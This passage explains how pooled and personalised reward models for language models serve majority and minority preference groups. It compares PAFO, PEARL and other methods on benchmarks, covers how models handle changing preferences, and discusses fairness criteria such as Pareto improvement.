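The population split 70 to 30 shows the harm of a pooled model at its worst. The model's lowest possible average loss is 0.61, but its loss for the minority is then 1.20. To minimise the loss of the worse-served group, it has to predict 50% every time, which gives everyone a loss of 0.69 and makes the model useless to them all. A personalised model could avoid this trade-off by learning which group each person belongs to.

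Personalised models don't always manage this. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, compared methods on the simulated users of PersonalLLM and on DSP, a benchmark with one common preference style and several rarer ones. The averages imply that minority users made up 15% of each test. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | PersonalLLM, all | DSP, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, all |
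|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 83.2 | 31.5 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 33.7 | 78.2 | 71.6 |
| P-RLHF (a code for each user) | 70.3 | 89.3 | 86.5 | 69.7 | 78.4 | 77.1 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 74.5 | 78.7 | 78.1 |

GPO, which adapted well to new PersonalLLM users in Dong and colleagues' tests, was wrong about minority users two thirds of the time on both benchmarks.

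On DSP, reweighting was 3.1 points more accurate than P-RLHF for the minority, but 2.0 points less accurate for the majority and 1.3 points less accurate overall. If the differences within each group stayed the same, the minority would have to grow from 15% to about 40% of users before reweighting matched P-RLHF overall. This is a rough estimate, because the two methods may differ in more than their weights. On PersonalLLM, reweighting was better for both groups, so protecting a minority doesn't always make results worse for the majority.

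PAFO first trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the specialists' predictions. It performed best for the minority on both benchmarks, with almost no loss for the majority. Group labels are necessary only during training. But PAFO's input includes a learned code for each user's ID, which a new user would not have, so these results don't show that it would protect minorities among new users.

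### When people change after adaptation

A model can also become outdated for a person it once predicted well. Suppose a user with a weight of 1 for detail has made 50 choices, and the weight then changes to −1. If the model counts all labels equally, it takes about 50 new choices just to bring the estimate back to zero. The more feedback someone has given, the longer the estimate takes to reflect a change.

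Discounting old labels speeds this up. If each label counts 5% less with every new one, the estimate reaches zero after about 14 choices, however long the history was. But the weights are then never more precise than they would be with about 39 labels counted equally, even if the person's tastes don't change.

How quickly real preferences drift is uncertain. In PRISM-X, nearly all participants stood by their 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour, although 47% edited them when given the chance, mostly in small ways. Kirk and colleagues grouped the wishes in these descriptions by theme and found that only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of people. This suggests that broad preferences are stable, but people can agree with an old statement of principles and still choose differently between two answers than they did before.

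Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, measured the damage from artificial drift. They trained a model on PRISM ratings, then inverted the ratings of some users, so that their favourite responses became the ones they liked least. The model had to pick one of four responses to each prompt. The table shows the average rating of its choices on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Share of users inverted | Random choice | No updates | Ordinary updates | PEARL |
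|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

The model without updates did no better than chance when half of the users changed, and worse than chance when three quarters did. PEARL tracks how certain the model is about each direction in feature space. When a prediction is surprisingly wrong, it raises the uncertainty only in the direction of that response, and then explores more. So if a user stops wanting long answers, the model doesn't have to relearn that they value accuracy. A method that discarded old data scored at most 0.560 when half of the users had their preferences inverted. Without drift, PEARL and ordinary updates did about equally well, at 0.681 and 0.684.

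These inversions are far more drastic than most real changes, since someone who liked accurate answers would suddenly dislike them. They also don't match PEARL's purpose, which is to handle changes in only some of a person's tastes. Both updating methods did better with 75% of users inverted than with 50%, probably because most users then agreed with each other again, but on the opposite preferences. The experiment shows that a model needs to keep learning after adaptation, but it doesn't show how often real users' tastes change enough to matter.

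### Whose loss should count

An average counts every user equally. Someone who didn't know which user they would be, and cared only about their expected loss, would choose the model with the lowest average loss. The average loss is also easier to estimate than the loss of the worst-served users, because a few badly measured users hardly affect it.

But a reward model can have a low average prediction loss and still favour answers that leave people less satisfied on average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that when people differ, standard reward-model training recovers a weighted average of their preferences, in which people with strong preferences count for less than they should. Suppose 70% of people have a weight of 1 for detail and 30% have a weight of −3. The true average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours the less detailed answer. But when one answer scores a point higher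 on detail, people choose it 53% of the time, so a pooled model learns a small positive weight and favours the more detailed answer. This is an error only if people with a weight of −3 care three times as much as people with a weight of 1. They may just choose more consistently.

Worst-served users deserve separate attention because average accuracy doesn't show who bears the mistakes. A model that is wrong 26% of the time may be slightly unreliable for everyone, or it may rarely suit some people and work well for the rest. In the PRISM simulation by Kirk and colleagues, letting 100 White Americans choose the model appeared to give the US population better average results than letting 100 representative Americans choose, but people who were not White were worse off. The worst-served also matter more when the future mix of users is unknown, since they may make up a large share of it.

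For personalisation, there is good reason to give them extra weight, because people whom the pooled model already serves well have little to gain. Minimising only the worst loss goes too far, because it leads to useless 50% predictions in the 70/30 population. A more moderate rule is to accept a new model only if it helps at least one group and makes none worse off, which Zhao and colleagues call a Pareto improvement. This rule prevents a developer from improving results for the majority by making them worse for the minority. But it doesn't require the developer to help people whom the existing model serves badly. In the 70/30 population, the minority's loss could stay at 1.20 indefinitely while every update passed the test.
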